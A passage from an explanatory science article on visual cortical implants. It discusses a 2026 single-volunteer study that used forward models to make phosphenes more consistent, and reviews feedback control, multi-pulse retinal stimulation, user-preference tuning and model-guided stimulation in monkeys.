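Any gain from the first row to the second would come from better patterns, and any further gain in the third would come from correcting for brain state. The trials would have to be in random order, because otherwise one method might be tested mostly when the man was most alert. Neither abstract describes the condition in the second row. Until someone reports it, the more consistent phosphenes are good evidence for the method as a whole, but only weak evidence that correcting for brain state caused the improvement.

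### Predicting what the man saw

The team also tested how well a computer could predict the man's reports from either the stimulation settings or the neural activity recorded afterwards. Beyeler writes that predictions from the settings alone were "basically at chance", while neural activity predicted detection, brightness and colour with high accuracy. UCSB also lists shape and size. In the published abstract, the team uses more restrained wording, calling the predictions from activity "substantially better". The group had already linked activity to percepts in a 2025 study of two volunteers, and the new study adds a direct comparison with the settings.

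If the man saw a phosphene on 80% of trials, a computer that always predicted "yes" would be right 80% of the time. "At chance" means that predictions based on the settings were no more accurate than this kind of guessing.

That is surprising, because current normally has a strong effect on detection, as it did for the woman in the earlier study. The man's currents may have covered too narrow a range to show this effect, or the program may have had too few examples. If each trial used a different combination of up to 96 currents, the same pattern would rarely have appeared twice, and the program would have had to estimate each electrode's effect on the percept from limited data.

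A recording of the cortex's response could predict the percept better than the stimulation settings for two reasons. It may contain new information about that particular trial, or it may just be easier for a program to learn from, because the cortex has already combined the effects of all the currents. The second reason could apply even if the cortex always responded to the same settings in the same way, in which case the recording would contain no information about the percept that wasn't already in the settings. Better predictions alone therefore don't show that the inconsistency came from the cortex responding differently to the same settings.

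Researchers could use the forward model to tell them apart. They could give it the settings and an average brain state, then predict the man's percepts from its output, which would contain no information about the individual trial beyond the settings. If this predicted his reports as well as the real recordings did, the advantage of recording would be mostly convenience. If the real recordings did better, they probably contained information about how the cortex had varied. An even simpler test would be to repeat a single pattern many times, because the settings would then be identical and couldn't explain differences between trials.

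Even so, the result makes it unlikely that all of the inconsistency arises after the cortex has responded. If it came entirely from the man's judgement or from later brain areas, activity near the electrodes should not have predicted his reports much better than the settings did. In the invented example of a 70 μA pulse and three equally common brain states, knowing the state as well as the current would raise the share of correct predictions from half to 75%. A recording of the response could raise it further, because it would also include chance variation in how the neurons reacted to that pulse.

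However, the activity could partly result from the percept. In the 2024 study by Granley and colleagues, remembering a phosphene seemed to change activity in V1, so noticing one might too. A recording made after stimulation might then show only that the man had noticed something. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only the earliest part of the response, but this is difficult with long pulse trains because signals have time to return from later areas before the pulses stop.

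Predicting a percept well also doesn't explain how it arises. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beyeler as saying that "what we put into the brain is not necessarily what the person perceives", and that the challenge is to learn more about this transformation. A program that predicts brightness from activity has found a correlation between them. To use it in an implant, an engineer would have to work backwards from the desired brightness to the activity that produces it. Many patterns of activity might go with the same report, and a pattern that the program predicts will look bright might not look bright to the man.

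The features that UCSB and Beyeler list don't include position, although it matters most for drawing a picture. Activity in V1 should be a good predictor of where a phosphene appears relative to the man's gaze. To predict where he will point, the computer would also need to know which way his eyes are turned.

### The manifold that limits control

Some targets were much easier to reach than others. The team could only produce responses that lay on the low-dimensional manifold of the cortex's own activity. This finding appears in the published abstract but not in the preprint's.

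Because neighbouring neurons tend to rise and fall together, a fairly small set of numbers describes most of the activity at the 96 recording sites:

r = m + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₖvₖ

Here r is the activity at all the sites and m is its average. Each v is a fixed pattern across the array, such as the left half being more active than the right, and each z is that pattern's current strength. If k is 10, ten numbers are enough to describe the activity at all 96 sites. The set of activity these patterns can produce is a manifold of dimension k. This formula describes a flat manifold, but a real one can curve. The abstract does not give the dimension of the manifold in the man's cortex.

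In the simplest case there are two recording sites that always have equal activity. The manifold is then a line, on which the first site equals the second. If the target is 22 at the first site and 18 at the second, the nearest possible response is 20 at both, which misses by

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

For a target of 30 and 10, the nearest response is again 20 at both, but the error is now about 14.1. No optimizer can get closer, however accurate its forward model. This would explain why, as Beyeler reports, control of the man's cortex got worse away from the manifold.

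The wiring of the cortex is a likely reason for the limit. Most of the response to a pulse comes through connections between neurons, as in the mouse recordings, so the existing connections largely determine where the activity goes. Similarly, a few hours of practice with a brain-computer interface do not change the motor cortex's repertoire of activity patterns.

The recording method might also exaggerate the limit. Stimulation interferes with recordings from the same array, as Antonio Lozano of Miguel Hernández University told Science Media Centre Spain in comments on the 2025 study. The interference is strongest in the first few milliseconds after a pulse, which is when the neurons it directly activates fire. If the team's recordings missed those spikes, they would mostly show the network's own reaction, which should resemble its usual activity. The team could then have missed some activity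 outside the manifold.

This restriction may not be a problem for a visual implant. As Discover Magazine's *Brain Implants Like Neuralink’s Blindsight Help Restore Sight, But Face Pixel Problems* explains, even a single star in the night sky makes hundreds of neurons with overlapping receptive fields fire. An implant would have to produce a similar pattern to create the same experience. If natural patterns are also the easiest to produce, an implant might be able to produce the most useful ones.

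The team found that the responses it achieved were on the manifold, but it did not show that it could reach every part of the manifold. The activity for a star or a letter may lie in a part that 96 electrodes cannot reach. Researchers also don't know which activity to aim for. In a sighted person, they could show a letter, record the response and use it as the target. The man in Elche could not see a letter, so the team defined its targets as patterns of neural activity, and a close match showed only that stimulation had produced the target pattern.

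### How far the results extend

Herrick calls the study a proof of concept. One participant is enough for that, but not to show how often the method would work. A method that works in only one person in 20 could still succeed in the first person who tries it. The man had lost his sight through a brain injury, and someone blind from an eye disease might respond differently.

Outside researchers raised related concerns about the 2025 study, which used the same kind of array in the same laboratory. John Pezaris told Science Media Centre Spain that the visual cortex and its response to stimulation vary significantly from person to person. Lozano, who has since rejoined Fernández's group, also called for tests in more people. Chris Klink, whose laboratory collaborates with Fernández's, said the human data are hard to replace because animals can't describe what they see, although experiments on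 them could explore the settings more systematically.

Each new user would need their own forward model. The team delivered 6,302 stimulations over 26 days, or about 242 a day, which would take only 16 minutes a day at one every four seconds, the interval in some of the earlier Spanish tests. That might be tolerable for someone with a 96-electrode implant, although setting up the equipment and describing the phosphenes would take more time. An implant with 1,000 electrodes would have 499,500 possible pairs, about 110 times as many, and nobody knows how much more training data it would require.

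Surgeons removed the array after six months, as planned, and DeepTech notes that its long-term safety and stability remain unknown. Pezaris mentions recent concerns that Utah arrays become less effective over several years. Because a closed-loop implant has to record from the cortex as well as stimulate it, this could be a bigger problem for it than for an open-loop one. If an electrode could still produce phosphenes but no longer detected neurons, an open-loop implant could keep using it, while the forward model would lose one of its measurements of the brain state.

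The man saw spots, patches of light and simple shapes. DeepTech points out that this is still far from recognising objects or reading, and the study reported no results on how well he could do either. More reliable phosphenes alone would not be enough, because one array covers so little of the visual field. Pezaris compares seeing with a single array to looking through a small tube with blurry vision. Several arrays would show more of the scene, but with current technology they would produce patches of vision with gaps between them.

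The consistency result also depends on the man's descriptions. His standard for what counted as a phosphene, or as a bright one, could have changed from day to day. Testing the methods in random order would spread such changes evenly across them, and not telling him which method had produced each pattern would keep his expectations from favouring one. Neural recordings don't depend on his judgement, so the evidence for better control of his neurons is stronger than the evidence for steadier phosphenes.

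UC Santa Barbara quotes Beyeler, who argues that a useful visual prosthesis "cannot rely on a fixed recipe" and has to learn how an individual brain responds. The study gives good reasons to abandon recipes that are the same for everyone or that treat each electrode separately. The improved predictions across sessions also suggest that a recipe should change from one day to the next. Whether it has to change before every pulse train is a separate question. That would be more demanding for engineers, because only then would the implant have to measure the brain continuously while the person uses it.

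## Other methods of correction, tested in simulations and animals

In the 2026 study, the computer chose the settings before stimulation began, using a measurement of the man's resting activity. Other groups have tried correcting during stimulation, or once for each user. Some have avoided the problem by using pulses simple enough to predict. They have tested these methods in simulations, isolated retinas, monkeys and sighted volunteers.

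### Feedback during stimulation

A feedback controller keeps correcting its own errors, as a thermostat does. A 2026 conference poster from Newcastle University, *Toward Reliable Visual Prosthetic Stimulation Under Highly Variable Spontaneous Activity*, tests one in a large simulated network of spiking neurons modelled on the primary visual cortex of higher mammals. The simulation stimulates the neurons with light instead of electrodes, a technique called optogenetics. In real tissue, researchers genetically modify neurons to make channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets current into the cell when light hits it.

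The poster compares open-loop stimulation with three standard controllers. The first is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. *Neuronal Response Clamp* (2010), which used one to control the responses of neurons, gives its output after the nth stimulus as

yₙ = g_P eₙ + g_I (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ) + g_D (eₙ − eₙ₋₁)

where eₙ is the wanted response minus the actual one, and each g is a fixed number. The controller therefore reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. A least mean squares (LMS) controller calculates the stimulation as a weighted sum of recent measurements, and after each error it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) uses a linear model of the system. As *Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* (2025) explains, it continuously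 adjusts its input to bring the system to a target state while minimising a cost, which usually combines the error with the amount of stimulation.

All three controllers reduced the tracking error (the gap between intended and actual activity), as well as the variability and delay of the response. The abstract doesn't give the size of these improvements, but it describes the differences between the controllers as minimal, so most of the benefit probably came from measuring the response rather than from the particular rule for reacting to it.

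The speed of the measurements determines which changes feedback can correct. In the earlier scar-tissue example, 40 μA produced a response of 18 instead of 20. Suppose a controller adds 1 μA after each trial for every unit of error. The current rises to 42 μA, then 43.1, then 43.7, approaching the correct 44.4, and after five trials the error has fallen to 0.1. But if the errors are random and differ on every trial, each correction responds to an error that has already gone, and the controller increases the variance of the response by 29%. To correct a change that lasts a fraction of a second, a controller has to act within the pulse train.

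In *Feasible closed-loop stimulation for neural latent dynamics control*, Johnsen, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared planning stimulation once per trial with correcting it throughout. They trained a simulated patch of cortex to produce the muscle signals for reaching in different directions, then removed the direction cue and used light to steer the network's activity instead. One controller planned the whole 1.1-second trial in advance, while the other took a new measurement and planned again every 10 milliseconds. With 100 channels divided about equally between light sources and recording electrodes, the controller that replanned reduced the tracking error by 66% compared with no stimulation. The controller that planned only once reduced it by about 20% at best.

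Johnsen and colleagues point out that other studies also call planning between trials "closed-loop". The 2026 study's method plans this way, so their result suggests that feedback during the train could improve it considerably. But the gain might be smaller for phosphenes, because the simulated trials were nearly seven times as long as the Spanish team's 166-millisecond trains, which gave a fixed plan more time to go wrong. The simulation also had only 125 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with roughly 65,000 in real cortex.

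Nobody has yet controlled patterns of activity across a population of neurons in this way in a living animal. Controlling a firing rate is easier. *Optogenetic feedback control of neural activity* describes a system that used light to control firing rates over periods from seconds to days, in both cultured neurons and living animals.

Calculation time also limits feedback. In Johnsen's simulation, using more than about 100 groups of lights no longer helped once the team included realistic computing delays. Bryan, Schwock and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation*, designed a forward model that makes a prediction in less than 0.2 milliseconds. It uses 20 milliseconds of brain activity as input, allows another 20 for equipment delays, and predicts the response to the light pulses that follow.

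Bryan and colleagues tested their model on recordings from the sensorimotor cortex of two macaques. The light pattern stayed the same throughout each session, so the differences between trials could not have come from the settings. Models that included the brain state made better predictions, and a separate statistical test showed that the response depended on it. The model needed less than 20 minutes of data and five minutes of training. At five pairs of pulses a second, 20 minutes is 6,000 pairs, nearly as many stimulations as the man in Elche received over 26 days. The forward model for his implant had much more to learn, though, because his currents varied across 96 electrodes. Bryan and colleagues have so far used their model to control activity only in simulations.

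Feedback during a pulse train is harder with electrodes because the pulses disrupt the recording. Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues write in *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex* (2022) that when a pulse saturates the amplifiers, researchers may have to discard the data recorded during stimulation. A controller would then have no data for adjusting the pulses during the train.

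They suggest waiting for a favourable phase of the brain's rhythm instead, which requires recording only before the pulse. On signals from a blind volunteer's visual cortex, their program estimated the phase to within about 20 degrees, or 6 milliseconds in a rhythm of 10 cycles per second. But the right phase comes only once every 100 milliseconds, so the implant could update its picture at most about ten times a second. At the time of the review, nobody had tested whether this timing helped people with electrodes inside the cortex.

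### Building a response from many small pulses

In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) tried to make each pulse predictable enough that it would not need correcting. They worked with retinas removed from macaques and rats, which they laid on a grid of 512 electrodes. They targeted retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain.

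The team first stimulated the macaque retinas through one electrode at a time, 27 times at each of 40 currents, and recorded how often each cell fired. That took about 553,000 pulses. Testing all 130,816 pairs of electrodes at every combination of currents would have taken 209 million stimuli, even without repeats. The effects of using electrodes together are hard to predict from their separate effects, so the team avoided using neighbouring electrodes at the same time. They built a library of 1,000 to 5,000 single-electrode pulses and combined them in rapid sequence, planned at intervals of 0.1 milliseconds. Later stages of vision add up signals over tens of milliseconds, so the brain should treat the pulses almost as if they had arrived together.

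At each step, the computer chooses the pulse c with the lowest value of

|s − A(P + p_c)|² + Σ |aₙ|² pₙ(1 − pₙ)

Here s is the intended image, P is the number of spikes expected from each cell so far, and p_c lists each cell's chance of firing in response to the new pulse. A converts spikes into an estimated image. The first term is the expected error in that image. The second adds up the unpredictability of each cell n, where pₙ is its chance of firing and aₙ is the effect of one of its spikes on the image. A cell's unpredictability is greatest when it fires half the time. So if two pulses would improve the image equally, the computer chooses the more reliable one.

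The team also kept the pulses from interfering with each other. The computer avoided cells it had targeted in the last 100 steps, and it could use two electrodes at once if they were more than 200 micrometres apart. At that distance, a pulse from one electrode changed a cell's threshold at the other by less than 5% on average.

In calculations based on the macaque recordings, this method reproduced images more accurately than the conventional approach, in which the brightness of the image near each electrode sets that electrode's current. The team then delivered the sequences to a living rat retina. The images reconstructed from its responses resembled the targets but were less accurate than predicted from the library. Shah and colleagues suggest that the cells' responses had drifted since the calibration, or that successive pulses had affected each other after all. They also had to space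 the pulses 3 milliseconds apart to separate the spikes from the electrical interference. A typical sequence of 225 pulses therefore took about two-thirds of a second instead of the intended 23 milliseconds, so the experiment did not test the method at full speed.

Using many pulses averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct for a change in the state of the tissue. Suppose each pulse has a 50% chance of making one cell fire. Then 20 pulses spread over neighbouring cells produce an average of 10 spikes, give or take about two. If the chance falls to 40% for all the cells, the average drops to eight, and adding more pulses still produces 20% fewer spikes than expected. The method is open-loop after calibration, so it can't detect such a change. Shah and colleagues list drifting responses and spontaneous activity among the problems to solve before anyone uses the method in a blind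 person's eye.

It may also be less suitable for the cortex. In the retina, the pulses usually activated a ganglion cell directly, making it fire once in less than a millisecond. In the mouse cortex, most of the response came through connections between neurons, so it lasted longer, and a second pulse would often arrive before the effects of the first had ended.

### Learning from the user's choices

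Human-in-the-loop optimization uses the person's own preferences to adjust the settings. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (Granley, Chalk and colleagues, 2023) describes a version designed for retinal implants. A neural network receives the desired image and 13 numbers that describe the user, such as the size of their phosphenes and the position of the implant. It calculates the pulse rate, current and pulse width for each of 225 electrodes. The computer searches for the 13 numbers, which apply to every image. Searching directly for the best values for all 675 settings would take far too many trials, and the result would apply to only one image.

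To find them, the user compares two percepts at a time and chooses the better one. The program assumes that

probability of choosing the first = Φ(g(φ₁) − g(φ₂))

where φ₁ and φ₂ are two possible sets of the 13 numbers, g is the user's unknown preference for each, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. After each choice, the program updates its estimate of g. It then compares the set it currently rates highest with one whose chance of winning is especially uncertain.

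In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 17 students, who looked at simulated implant vision on a monitor. Each student made 60 choices to tune the settings, then 39 more to compare the result with a conventional method. In the standard test, 16 of the 17 preferred the tuned version. All 17 did when the program began with thresholds that were wrong by up to 300%, and 14 did when the simulated users were unlike any in the network's training data.

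This method's 13 numbers describe lasting features of a person's eye and implant. None of them represents brain state, so the settings don't adjust from moment to moment. Each choice also provides very little information. At an assumed ten seconds per choice, 60 choices take ten minutes, during which the cortex would pass through many different states. The resulting numbers work well on average. Repeating the process every few weeks could correct for slow drift, but not for changes between trials.

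Inconsistent phosphenes would also make the choices less reliable, since a user might reject the better settings just because the cortex was less responsive when the implant used them. The students didn't have this problem, because the simulation always produced the same picture from the same settings. But the method may tolerate some inconsistency, since it still worked in the 2023 simulations when users chose at random on two out of three trials.

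### Model-designed stimulation in monkeys

Zou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also tested computer-designed settings in living macaques. In *MindSight*, they trained a neural network to convert pictures into voltages for electrodes in the animals' visual cortex. During training, a simple formula predicted how the current would spread, and a decoder that had learned from the monkeys' responses to real pictures converted the simulated activity back into an image. The network also had to produce suitable phosphenes in van der Grinten's simulator.

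Two monkeys then received a stimulation pattern, without seeing anything on a screen, and had to choose the matching shape. They did well with two options, and their accuracy fell to chance as soon as the team turned off the stimulation. With four options, they scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. The team reports steadier performance than in a similar 2020 experiment, but that experiment used different monkeys and some different shapes.

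MindSight does not use recordings of ongoing brain activity as an input, so the same picture always leads to the same settings. Its "cortex-state transition process" is the formula for how current spreads. MindSight's reliability may come partly from using many electrodes. In earlier tests, the team had found that at least 16 channels had to be active together to produce an effective phosphene, so they penalised the network for using too few. The monkeys' results show that a fixed pattern can be reliable enough to distinguish a few shapes, though the phosphenes could still have varied in brightness or size.

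Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, did something similar in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to whole objects. Two macaques judged which of two pictures looked more like a third, and a model predicted how stimulation at each electrode would shift their choices. The predicted and actual shifts had a correlation of 0.53, so the predictions accounted for about 28% of the variation between sites. The team matched the model to each monkey's brain using recordings made two to four days before each session, and assumed a baseline firing rate of 30 spikes a second on every trial. Regular recordings could therefore correct for changes over days but not between trials. In a second experiment, the team could test only one monkey because the signals from the other's electrodes had deteriorated.

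### Simulations, animals and one human participant

A simulation can replay the same spontaneous activity with different controllers. Researchers can't replay a person's brain activity, so they have to compare averages over many trials. Johnsen and colleagues repeated their simulations with eight sets of random numbers and varied the density of neurons, the width of the light beams and the amount of training data. In some tests, they gave the controller the true state of the network, which no electrode array could measure. This let them study the limits of stimulation separately from measurement errors.

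Zou and colleagues used sighted animals, so they could record responses to real pictures, which the team in Elche could not. But the same activity may not produce the same percept in someone who has been blind for years.

However, a simulation contains only the causes of variation that its programmers included. A controller that compensates for simulated spontaneous activity might still fail in a cortex affected by fatigue, scarring or lingering effects of the last phosphene. A monkey that picks the right shape can't describe how bright it looked, or whether it looked the same as the previous one.

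Simulated users can also be misleading. Those in the 2023 study tended to choose whichever percept was mathematically closer to the target. When Schoinas and colleagues compared these predicted choices with their students' actual choices, the two agreed only about half the time, no better than chance.
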